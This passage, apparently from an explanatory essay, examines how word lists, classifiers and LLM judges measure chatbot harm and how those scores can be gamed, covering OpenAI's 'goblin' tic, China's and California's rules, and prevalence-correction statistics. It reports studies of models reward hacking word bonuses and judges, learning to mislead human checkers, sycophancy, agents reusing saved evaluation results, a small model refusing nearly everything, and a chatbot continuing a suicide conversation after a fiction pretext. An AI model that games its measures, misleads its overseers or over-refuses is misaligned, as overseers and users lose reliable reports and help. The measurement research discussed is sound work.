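If filtering makes a word rare in the training data, the model will rarely write it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) require providers to filter all training data, and accept keywords as one method. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. The standard also suggests improving the model with a bank of test questions and then retesting it. If a provider retests with the same questions, a better result may show only that the model has learned the answers.

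A developer can tell a chatbot not to use certain terms, as OpenAI did with "goblins". The instruction takes one sentence and no retraining.

**Adding approved phrases.** When a listed phrase counts in a chatbot's favor, the developer can add it to every reply. An apology at the start would make every answer count as a refusal on many phrase lists, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed that it can also sway LLM judges. Similarly, a helpline number at the end would make every answer match a list of crisis resources.

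*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, shows how to check whether disclaimers are driving a ranking. It scores disclaimers separately from six other qualities. When the researchers recalculated the results without the disclaimer score, the 25 models gained between 0.002 and 0.039 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and their order stayed the same.

A company can also improve its score without changing the chatbot by choosing a shorter list, a stricter matching rule, a different denominator or a more favorable period. Scores from LLM judges can be changed in similar ways. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that changing only the wording of the judge's instructions shifted the measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24.2 percentage points and reversed the order of some models.

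A developer can lower a chatbot's word-list score without bad intentions. Shortening replies to save money will also lower the share that contain a listed word. Picking the version with the best score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a chatbot on 1,000 replies each, and the list would flag 3% of replies from every version in the long run. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 2.2% on average, just by chance. If the developer releases that version, its score will probably rise again.

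### What happened when researchers drove toxicity scores down

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how far they could lower a model's scores on Perspective, the toxicity classifier, and what else changed when they did. They used a model with 1.4 billion parameters that continued a piece of text rather than chatting. They tried three methods, alone and combined:

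- removing training documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective (the strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents)
- generating up to four continuations and keeping the first that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic
- steering the model away from toxic text as it wrote

The model generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

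| Version | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| All three methods | 1% | 8% |

The original model was itself trained on C4, the word-filtered collection of web pages. GPT-2, whose training data contained about seven times the share of toxic documents, scored 48% and 88%. The original model did barely better than GPT-2 when given a prompt to continue, but much better without one (16% against 33%). The models also differed in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

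Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version. The ratings showed that the text had become less toxic, and average human ratings mostly fell as Perspective's scores fell. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Goodhart's law, because people still noticed an improvement after the developers had optimized a flawed measure hard.

But Perspective became less reliable at identifying the toxic text that remained. After strong filtering, the raters judged most of the continuations it scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, though few scored that high, and the raters saw only three such continuations from the version with all three methods. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged 32%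 to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. A developer who kept lowering the score would increasingly have been removing mentions of gay people.

The strictest filter also worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text to about the level of a model a third of its size. Predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and for tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern for African American English and for text with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

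After filtering, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. But human raters found the continuations for the two groups of prompts about equally toxic.

### Training against newer measures

Developers now often train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies, a classifier or LLM judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. This optimizes for the score much more strongly than a developer who checks it once a month would.

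One recent experiment comes close to training on a word list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with an LLM judge and added a bonus whenever a reply contained certain words. The model was exploiting the bonus by step 91 of training on medical questions and by step 116 on following instructions. It took more than 450 steps on each task to exploit a bonus for praising its own answer.

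Once the model was exploiting the word bonus, its score without the bonus fell or stopped rising. On a separate test of following instructions, training with the bonus lowered its score from 31.7 to 27.3, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. On medical questions, training with the bonus raised its score from 42.8 to 44.4, less than the rise to 47.4 without the bonus.

LLM judges have weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a judge check answers against a list of criteria. They then checked the judge with three stronger models that played no part in training. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15%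 and 21%.

The criteria remained flawed even with a better judge. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. A list of approved phrases has the same weakness, because a reply can score well by including the phrases even if the rest of it is bad.

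The effect of training on a measure can also depend on whether the measure is used as a probability or as a yes or no. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained models with Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. They defined missed harm as replies to harmful requests that Jev confidently passed but a separate classifier labelled unsafe. When the reward was based on the probability, missed harm fell in all 11 runs, though in four the fall could have been due to chance. In one run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful requests. In the two runs where they turned the same probability into a yes or no, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

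Yet the yes-or-no version did better than the original model on a standard test of harmful requests, failing about 16% of the time instead of 29%. A developer who looked only at that test would have seen no problem. A word list also gives a yes or no for each reply, so it is probably more like this version, the worse of the two. The amount of missed harm is uncertain, though. In an audit of two runs with the probability reward, people judged only 13% of the suspected misses harmful, and they often disagreed with each other.

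When the open classifier WildGuard was used as the reward, it missed harmful replies significantly more often in one of two training runs, according to a second model used as a check. Most of these replies opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for, so a phrase list would also miss them.

Not every flaw gets exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges of math answers that accept some worthless replies, such as a lone bracket. They predicted which trick a model would exploit first from

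$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot a$$

where *N* is the number of replies per training step, *p* is how often the model already uses the trick, and *a* is how often the judge accepts it. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. But the researchers had first taught the model the tricks, and untaught models exploited none of them within 300 steps.

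For a word list, *a* is 1 for any harmful reply that contains no listed word. How quickly a chatbot learned to exploit the list would then depend on how often it already writes such replies. DialoGPT, for example, wrote nearly all of its offensive replies without a listed term, so it would have had to change little to exploit the list.

Training can also improve a safety score by making a chatbot useless. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small model trained only on a safety classifier's score refused almost everything, although larger models did not.

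Good evidence suggests that some gains are real. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports training a model against one safety classifier and testing it with another from a different family. The model improved on 8 of 11 measures, which would be unlikely if it had only learned the first classifier's quirks.

Human ratings can also rise without the chatbot getting much better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards designed to imitate human judgment. The training made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. People with three minutes to check an answer about a long text accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before the training. When people had ten minutes to check a computer program, the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose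 by 18 percentage points.

These experiments used different tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how the measures rank by ease of gaming. But gaming a word list can take much less effort than gaming a judge. A developer with a copy of the list can get a score of zero with a few lines of code, while a model has to learn a judge's weakness during training.

### Which defences work?

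**Keeping the list secret** prevents a developer from blocking exactly the words that count toward the score. There is some indirect evidence that word lists become less useful once they are public. "Delve" and "intricate" became known as signs of ChatGPT's writing in spring 2024, and *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) shows that both then became less common in scientific abstracts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 such words in papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Eleven had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those had fallen below their old level by 2026. The shifts toward denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, which nobody was trying to hide, did not reverse. Writers may have started avoiding the famous words, or newer models may simply use them less.

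Keeping a word list secret offers only limited protection, because most lists of slurs overlap and a developer can guess much of a hidden one. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the list for words like "gay", and being open to inspection is one of the main advantages of counting words.

**Rotating the list** has similar limits. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, picks the judge's instructions at random for each call so that a model can't adapt to one fixed version. An evaluator could similarly draw words from a larger pool, but a chatbot that avoids the whole pool would still score zero. The count would also still miss harm expressed in ordinary words. As with any updated list, the evaluator would have to recount old replies after each draw.

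**A second measure that is not used in training** is a much better defence, and it is how most of these studies detected gaming. It should be a different kind of measure, because similar tools miss similar things, and a second word list would be a particularly poor check on the first. Jev confidently passed 30 harmful replies in one test set, and another safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the same 30. Lee and colleagues calculate that the overlap would have been about three if the two classifiers' errors had been unrelated. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught at most one of ten harmful replies that people had identified among those Jev passed.

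The system being tested must also have no access to the second measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that scored 100% by using saved results from earlier evaluations, which they found in their workspace. Runs that didn't use saved results scored 35% to 89%. The second measure also becomes a target if a developer keeps choosing the version that scores best on it.

An outside audit makes this separation easier to maintain. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, uses several specialized language models to judge replies and has people rate a small share of the replies to check the models' judgments. But a benchmark uses prepared prompts, so to audit a chatbot in use, outsiders would need a random sample of real conversations that the company hadn't picked, with users' privacy protected.

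**Publishing the method** does little to stop a company from rewording replies to avoid listed words, but it is the best defence against changing how they are counted. A company can announce the matching rule, denominator and period before it counts anything, so that it can't choose them after seeing the results. An auditor could still keep the current word list secret, then publish it when a new list replaces it, along with the old replies' scores on both lists.

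## What have word counts shown about chatbots already in use?

Companies, lawyers and lawmakers have counted words or stock messages in real chatbot conversations, or required others to. The best-documented case is about the word "goblin".

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the chatbot's metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

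A 175% rise means the word "goblin" became 2.75 times as common, whether it first appeared in one reply in a thousand or one in a million. OpenAI did not find how often it appeared especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI split the count by "personality", a setting that lets users choose the chatbot's tone. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblins. Mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as high in Nerdy as in everything else:

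$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* gives OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions of goblins became about 40 times as common with the Nerdy personality and 8 times as common with Quirky, but hardly changed with Professional and Efficient. OpenAI reasoned that a trend from the wider internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

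People who like fantasy games may be more likely to choose a nerdy chatbot, though, and to ask it about goblins. OpenAI addressed that possibility next by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written to the same task during training, some with a creature word and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets. If the scores had been unrelated to those words, the expected figure would be about half.

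This is good evidence that the reward favored replies with goblins in them, but not that it favored the word itself. Those replies were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation that training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded replies happened to contain goblins, and the model learned to mention goblins along with the style. OpenAI also reused the model's replies as training data, which could have reinforced the habit.

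The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies written without the Nerdy instructions. The figures from deployed chatbots are less consistent, since mentions barely changed under the Professional personality. Perhaps an instruction to sound professional is enough to prevent such mentions.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training, and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. The instruction forbids talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

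From then on, counting mentions of goblins in Codex mostly measured how well the model followed that instruction. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone can check how the model behaves without it. A company that used an instruction to suppress a more harmful habit would also have good reason to test its model with the instruction removed.

### Why the goblin count worked

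"Goblin" is a better word to count than "frog" because it is seldom relevant in a chatbot's answers. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data for other creatures, it found that raccoons and pigeons were tics too, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A person or another model had to check what each text was about, because the totals alone don't separate tics from legitimate uses.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, suggest reporting two numbers for each word or phrase. One, *I*, is the familiar share of replies that contain it. The other counts only the replies where a reader finds it unwarranted:

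$$U = \frac{\text{replies that contain it where a reader finds it unwarranted}}{\text{all replies}}$$

Suppose "goblin" and "frog" each appear in 50 of 10,000 replies. *I*, the share of replies containing the word, is 0.5% for both. If readers find 45 of the goblins and 5 of the frogs unwarranted, *U*, the share of replies where the word is unwarranted, is 0.45% for "goblin" and 0.05% for "frog". A program can compute *I* by counting, but computing *U* requires judging each use in context. The two numbers are close for a very specific word like "goblin", so *I* is a reasonable substitute for *U* for such words.

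OpenAI could also compare the goblin count with its own earlier models, and it knew when each new model came out. Outsiders often don't know when a model has changed. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi launched its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Someone who counted repetitions that month without knowing about the replacement might have credited the change to their own prompts.

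The users also have to stay roughly the same. A count of "goblin" would probably rise in late October whatever OpenAI did. Splitting the count by personality helped because Halloween affects users of every chatbot personality, while the reward applied only to the Nerdy one.

OpenAI's staff and users first noticed that "goblin" was appearing oddly often, and a count then showed that this was more than a few people's impression. A fixed list of slurs and crisis words would not have included "goblin".

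An alternative is to track every word and look for the ones that have become unexpectedly common. Wu and colleagues recount that Kobak and colleagues did this with more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. The estimate depends on the study's model of how vocabulary would otherwise have changed, and it can't show whether a chatbot wrote any particular abstract. Similarly, the goblin count pointed to a fault in training, although a single "little goblin" could be, in OpenAI's words, "harmless, even charming".

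### Does "yes" mean that a chatbot agrees too much?

The Washington Post found that ChatGPT opened far more replies with words like "yes" than with "no". This could be a sign that the chatbot flatters its users, but "yes" is often the correct answer, so the count alone doesn't establish flattery.

A chatbot can also flatter a user without using the word "flattery." If a user plans to quit a job and put their savings into lottery tickets, the chatbot can encourage them by saying "You've clearly thought this through." Wu and colleagues define sycophancy by what the chatbot does, such as agreeing without support, praising out of proportion, or reversing an answer under pressure without new evidence. Checking for any of these means comparing what the chatbot endorsed with what the situation warranted.

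The count of "yes" openings also lacks a baseline, because we don't know how often a good adviser would have said yes to the same people. Wu and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues that used human responses as a baseline. The 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. The humans could have been too harsh, but Cheng and colleagues also found evidence of harm, which a count of "yes" openings can't provide. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict.

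Counting praise could still help spot a sudden change. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model overly validating, a problem that its standard evaluations and user preference signals had missed. A jump in phrases like "great question" might have given OpenAI an early warning, though people would still have needed to read the replies.

### Two counts from one chat history

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his death. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, gives several word counts from Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, including 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts are one side's allegations.

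OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both counts could be correct. The main US helpline is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that names it may add one to both the complaint's total and OpenAI's. If 100 referrals each used the name once, they would account for about 8% of the 1,275 mentions, leaving the rest unexplained.

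The complaint stresses that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But chatbots usually write much more than their users. If ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as Adam, the two would have mentioned suicide at about the same rate per word. The ratio therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT kept bringing up the subject. To find that out, someone would have to read the conversations and note who raised it each time.

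More than 100 referrals don't show that ChatGPT acted safely, either. According to the complaint, it suggested that Adam seek help and then continued the harmful conversation. In one quoted exchange, ChatGPT first resisted and offered crisis resources, but answered after Adam said he was building a character. Counting referrals would classify that exchange as a success. The strongest evidence in the complaint is the quoted replies, and the totals add little.

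The complaint also reports that OpenAI's moderation system, which is a classifier rather than a word list, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. The same person's earlier messages serve as a baseline for this count.

Part of the rise in flags may reflect heavier use. According to the complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so the number of flags may have grown about as fast as the number of chats. A researcher would have to correct for this to tell whether his conversations had become darker. But 20 flagged messages a week from a teenager are reason enough to check on him, however many chats he is having.

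The number of alerts also depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% and only 23 scored above 90%. An alert then has to lead to action. The complaint's central allegation about the flags is that OpenAI's systems tracked the decline but never stopped it.

### China's keyword libraries

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China include word lists in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), China's national standard for generative AI. Besides filtering training data, providers must use keywords, classifiers and other means to detect illegal or "unhealthy" messages from users, and may suspend users who keep sending them. If a model runs on a phone or other device, providers must check its replies with tools such as a keyword library, and update the library when the device is online.

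An appendix to the standard, included for reference, recommends a library of at least 10,000 terms, updated at least weekly. It sets minimums for 17 of the standard's 31 risks. The minimum is 200 terms for each of eight risks, including terrorism, obscenity and incitement to subvert state power, and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500 terms, so a provider can choose which risks the other 7,500 cover.

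The other 14 risks have no minimum. They include endangering someone's physical or mental health, violating privacy, and giving inaccurate answers in medical or counseling services. The standard gives no reason for the difference, but most of these harms don't involve distinctive words.

The test also lists harming the national image as a risk, so a truthful answer could conceivably count as unsafe. Passing the test is evidence of safety only for someone who accepts that definition of "safe".

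The recommended test combines human review with technical checks such as keywords and classifiers. An evaluator applies each method separately to the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and the chatbot needs a pass rate of at least 90% on each. A chatbot that expressed harmful content in ordinary words might pass the technical check but should fail the human one.

For training data, the pass mark is 96% for checks by people and 98% for automatic checks. The higher mark makes sense if the automatic check misses things that people would catch, though the standard gives no reason for it. The automatic check is useful here because it covers at least 10% of all the data, far more than people could read.

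The standard also prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything, which counting refusals alone would allow. People check at least 300 answers to questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 300 to questions that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second.

These pass rates come from prepared questions, so they don't measure how often ordinary users receive an unsafe answer. A provider can reasonably infer only that its chatbot passed a human check on a known set of questions. The keyword check on the model's replies adds little to that conclusion, but a provider can repeat it daily at almost no cost.

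### California's count of crisis referrals

California will require operators of companion chatbots to count one kind of message, referrals to a crisis service. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to make these referrals when users express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how many they made in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports.

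Referral notices are easy to count correctly, unlike uses of the word "suicide". The operator issues the notices, so its records can show exactly when each one appeared, but the total is much harder to interpret.

Here is an invented example. Two operators each have 100,000 conversations in a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 1,000 of them.

| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,000 conversations it detects | 90% | 40% |
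| Share of the other 99,000 it wrongly flags | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Correct referrals | 900 | 400 |
| Mistaken referrals | 99 | 594 |
| Referrals reported | 999 | 994 |

The reported numbers are almost the same, but operator X reaches more than twice as many people who need help. It is also unclear whether a rise or a fall in referrals is better. Referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because the detector has improved, or because the company has started adding the notice where it isn't needed, such as in replies about sad films.

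The law limits the report to the number of referrals and the operator's protocols, so it leaves out the number of users and conversations. A company with ten times as many users will probably report many more referrals, so readers will need to find the number of users elsewhere to interpret the count.

An earlier version of the bill would have required different counts. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that version, operators would have had to count the times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and the times the chatbot brought up the subject, and undergo regular independent audits. The second count would at least have separated raising the subject from responding to it, which the totals in the Raine complaint don't do. Its accuracy would have depended on how each operator decided who raised the subject, which an auditor could have checked.

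The final law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a Future of Privacy Forum article, Hanson reports that no known method is both scalable and highly accurate outside strict clinical settings. Language models do fairly well when a user states suicidal intent openly, but are inconsistent with indirect statements. In one test, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, "but not how or when it would happen". The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

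A list of suicide terms would miss that message too, unless it included "death", but then it would also flag messages about history homework. Hanson expects such misses to make it hard for operators to report accurately. If a company missed most indirect statements, its referral count could look reassuringly low.

A later California bill would use detection to pause the conversation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a "credible crisis expression" could stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the expression in context. This makes false alarms more harmful, since one would cut off someone who only wanted to talk about a novel. But it also has a person review the match before anyone draws a conclusion from it, which is when human review is most useful.

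### An alarm is easier to build than a certificate

A word list can be a good alarm even if it misses nearly all harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day, 1,000 of them harmful. The list flags 70 of the harmful replies and 30 harmless ones. On an ordinary day, chance alone would move that total of 100 by about 20 in either direction.

If an update tripled the number of harmful replies and the list caught the same share as before, the count would rise to about 240. Anyone watching it would see the change within a day, even though the list would still miss 93% of harmful replies.

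If the update instead adds 2,000 harmful replies in ordinary words, the total stays at about 100 and no alarm goes off, even though the chatbot has become just as dangerous as in the first case. A company could start reading replies because of the first result, but it would be wrong to take the second as a sign that the update was safe. It could certify safety from a low count only if it knew that harmful replies nearly always contain listed words, and for most kinds of harm they don't.

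An alarm also has to produce few enough false alerts that people keep responding to it. If a company tracks each term in a 10,000-term library separately, and sets each alert to go off by chance one week in a hundred, it will get about 100 false alerts a week. Splitting the counts by personality or language would add many more. If the company responds only when a term triggers an alert two weeks in a row, chance will produce about one case a week, which a person can check by reading the replies. This delays the response by a week, which is acceptable when a chatbot mentions goblins too often but too long when it has started encouraging users to hurt themselves.

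## Can a word count be corrected into an estimate of harm?

A word list used as an alarm only has to detect a change in the number of flagged replies. To estimate how many replies are harmful, an evaluator also needs the list's error rates, which have to be measured against some human labels. The algebra is easy, but the accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### Mostly a count of false alarms

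Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies, and 0.1% of them are harmful. A word list flags 40% of the harmful replies (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 9,990 | 10,390 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 989,010 | 989,610 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 3.9% of the flagged replies are harmful, and the flagged share of all replies, 1.04%, is ten times the true share of harmful replies. This overestimate is hard to tolerate because the flagged share barely rises or falls with the amount of harm. If the developer halves the number of harmful replies, the number of flagged replies falls by only about 2%, to 10,195. If harm stays the same but users ask more about medicines or crime novels, the false-positive rate might rise from 1% to 1.2%, which would increase the number of flagged replies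 by about 19%, to 12,388.

So a large real improvement barely shows, and a harmless change of topic looks like a crisis.

### The textbook correction

Medical screening has the same problem, because a test for a rare disease mostly finds healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard remedy in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It starts from the earlier formula for the flagged share *q*, in terms of the true share of harmful replies *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

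$$q = rp + f(1-p) = f + (r-f)\,p$$

Solving for *p*, and writing *s* for the specificity, which is 1 − *f*, gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{q + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

For the example,

$$p = \frac{0.01039 + 0.99 - 1}{0.40 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00039}{0.39} = 0.1\%$$

With the correct specificity of 99%, the formula recovers the right answer exactly. If the evaluator instead believes the specificity is 98.9%, the numerator becomes −0.00061 and the estimated share of harmful replies is −0.16%. With a specificity of 99.1%, the estimate is +0.36%. The estimate depends on a difference of 0.039 percentage points between the flagged share and the false-positive rate, so an error of 0.1 points in the specificity is larger than the difference itself. To estimate the specificity to within 0.01 points, people would have to label about 3.8 million harmless replies, nearly four times as many as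 there are.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to check whether titles that language models recommended were in a catalog. For the film catalog, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The researchers sensibly kept the raw rates as their main result.

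Another option is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a judge of whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. This is reasonable when the target is fairly common. For the chatbot, it would replace a meaningless estimate of −0.16% with a published rate of zero, even though 1,000 replies were harmful.

The correction also fails when a measure never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while people reading the same conversations confirmed 23 defects. When *q* is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the recall is. It would do the same for a word list that finds nothing in a polite modern chatbot's replies.

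The correction can work well when the thing being counted is common. For the stronger jailbreak that Wan and colleagues tested, the correction raises the success rates from the refusal phrase list from 76.5% and 83.1% to 89% and 97%, within the range that most of their other methods gave. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the error rates used in the correction come from replies to the weaker jailbreak.

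### Correcting LLM judges

Several recent papers apply the formula to LLM judges, which usually have better error rates than word lists. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a margin of error that counts the uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged share. In their notation adapted to ours, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

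$$\frac{1}{(r+s-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of replies the judge has rated, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people have labelled. Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more human labels.

If people have to label replies anyway, a report could simply give the share they find harmful. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge's corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, and none met that condition. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did. The corrected estimate has its biggest advantage when about half of the cases are positive, far above 0.1%.

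The denominator, $r+s-1$, is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking it before trusting any corrected figure, because a small denominator magnifies every error in the numerator. Checking it isn't enough for rare harms. In the example, the correction is useless even though the denominator, 0.39, is mediocre rather than terrible.

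### Reading flagged and unflagged replies separately

An audit avoids the formula by having people read replies. The auditor draws one random sample from the flagged replies and another from the unflagged ones, then scales each up to the size of its group:

$$\text{harmful replies} = 10{,}390 \times h_{\text{flagged}} + 989{,}610 \times h_{\text{unflagged}}$$

where each *h* is the share of that sample that people judged harmful. Reading 1,000 flagged replies would turn up about 38 harmful ones, which is enough to estimate the 400 caught harms to within about 120.

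Missed harms are hard to estimate because they are rare among the unflagged replies. The 600 here make up 0.06% of those replies, so a random sample of 1,000 contains none about 55% of the time. Finding none is weak evidence that few were missed, because when *n* randomly chosen replies include no harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95% limit). For a sample of 1,000, that limit is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed harms among all the unflagged replies, about five times the actual number.

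Human readers miss flaws too, so they need to read somewhat more than this rule suggests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a reader who catches 80% of flaws must find none in about 75 transcripts to rule out a 5% flaw rate. The same calculation for a 0.1% rate gives about 3,700 transcripts.

Mohl and colleagues also show how hard recall is to measure. They used language models to scan records of AI agents' work for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. They aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark, and weighted each record by how many others it represented. They wanted 100 confirmed flaws but had trouble finding that many, even though flaws were far more common than harm is in the example. For one type of flaw, they estimated a scanner's recall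 at 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports that a language model's labels for psychological risk factors in chatbot replies agreed with a human annotator's 92.4% of the time. Because risky replies were rare, the researchers picked a sample with more of them, and they note that the figure describes agreement on that sample, not on replies in general. An auditor who averages such a sample with a representative one, without weighting the two, will greatly overstate harm.

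Readers should also not know which replies the list flagged. In the audit by Mohl and colleagues, reviewers could see the scanner's output, and in the study of recommended titles, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. Seeing these results could have made people more likely to agree with them.

### How much weight should the word list get?

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general way to combine many cheap measurements with a few good ones. Run the word list on everything, then have people label a random sample and see how far off the list is there. Subtract that error from the overall figure:

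$$\text{estimate} = q - (q_{\text{sample}} - h_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people read 10,000 of the million replies and find 10 harmful, while the list flags 104 of the same 10,000. In this sample, the flagged rate is 0.94 percentage points higher than the harmful rate. Subtracting that difference from the 1.039% flagged across all million replies gives an estimated harmful rate of about 0.1%.

The method doesn't assume the list is accurate, so a bad list widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the result. Here only 1,000 of the million replies are harmful, but the list and the readers would disagree about 10,590. The correction term therefore varies much more from sample to sample than the human labels do alone.

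A refinement, PPI++, adds a weight λ that says how much attention to pay to the list:

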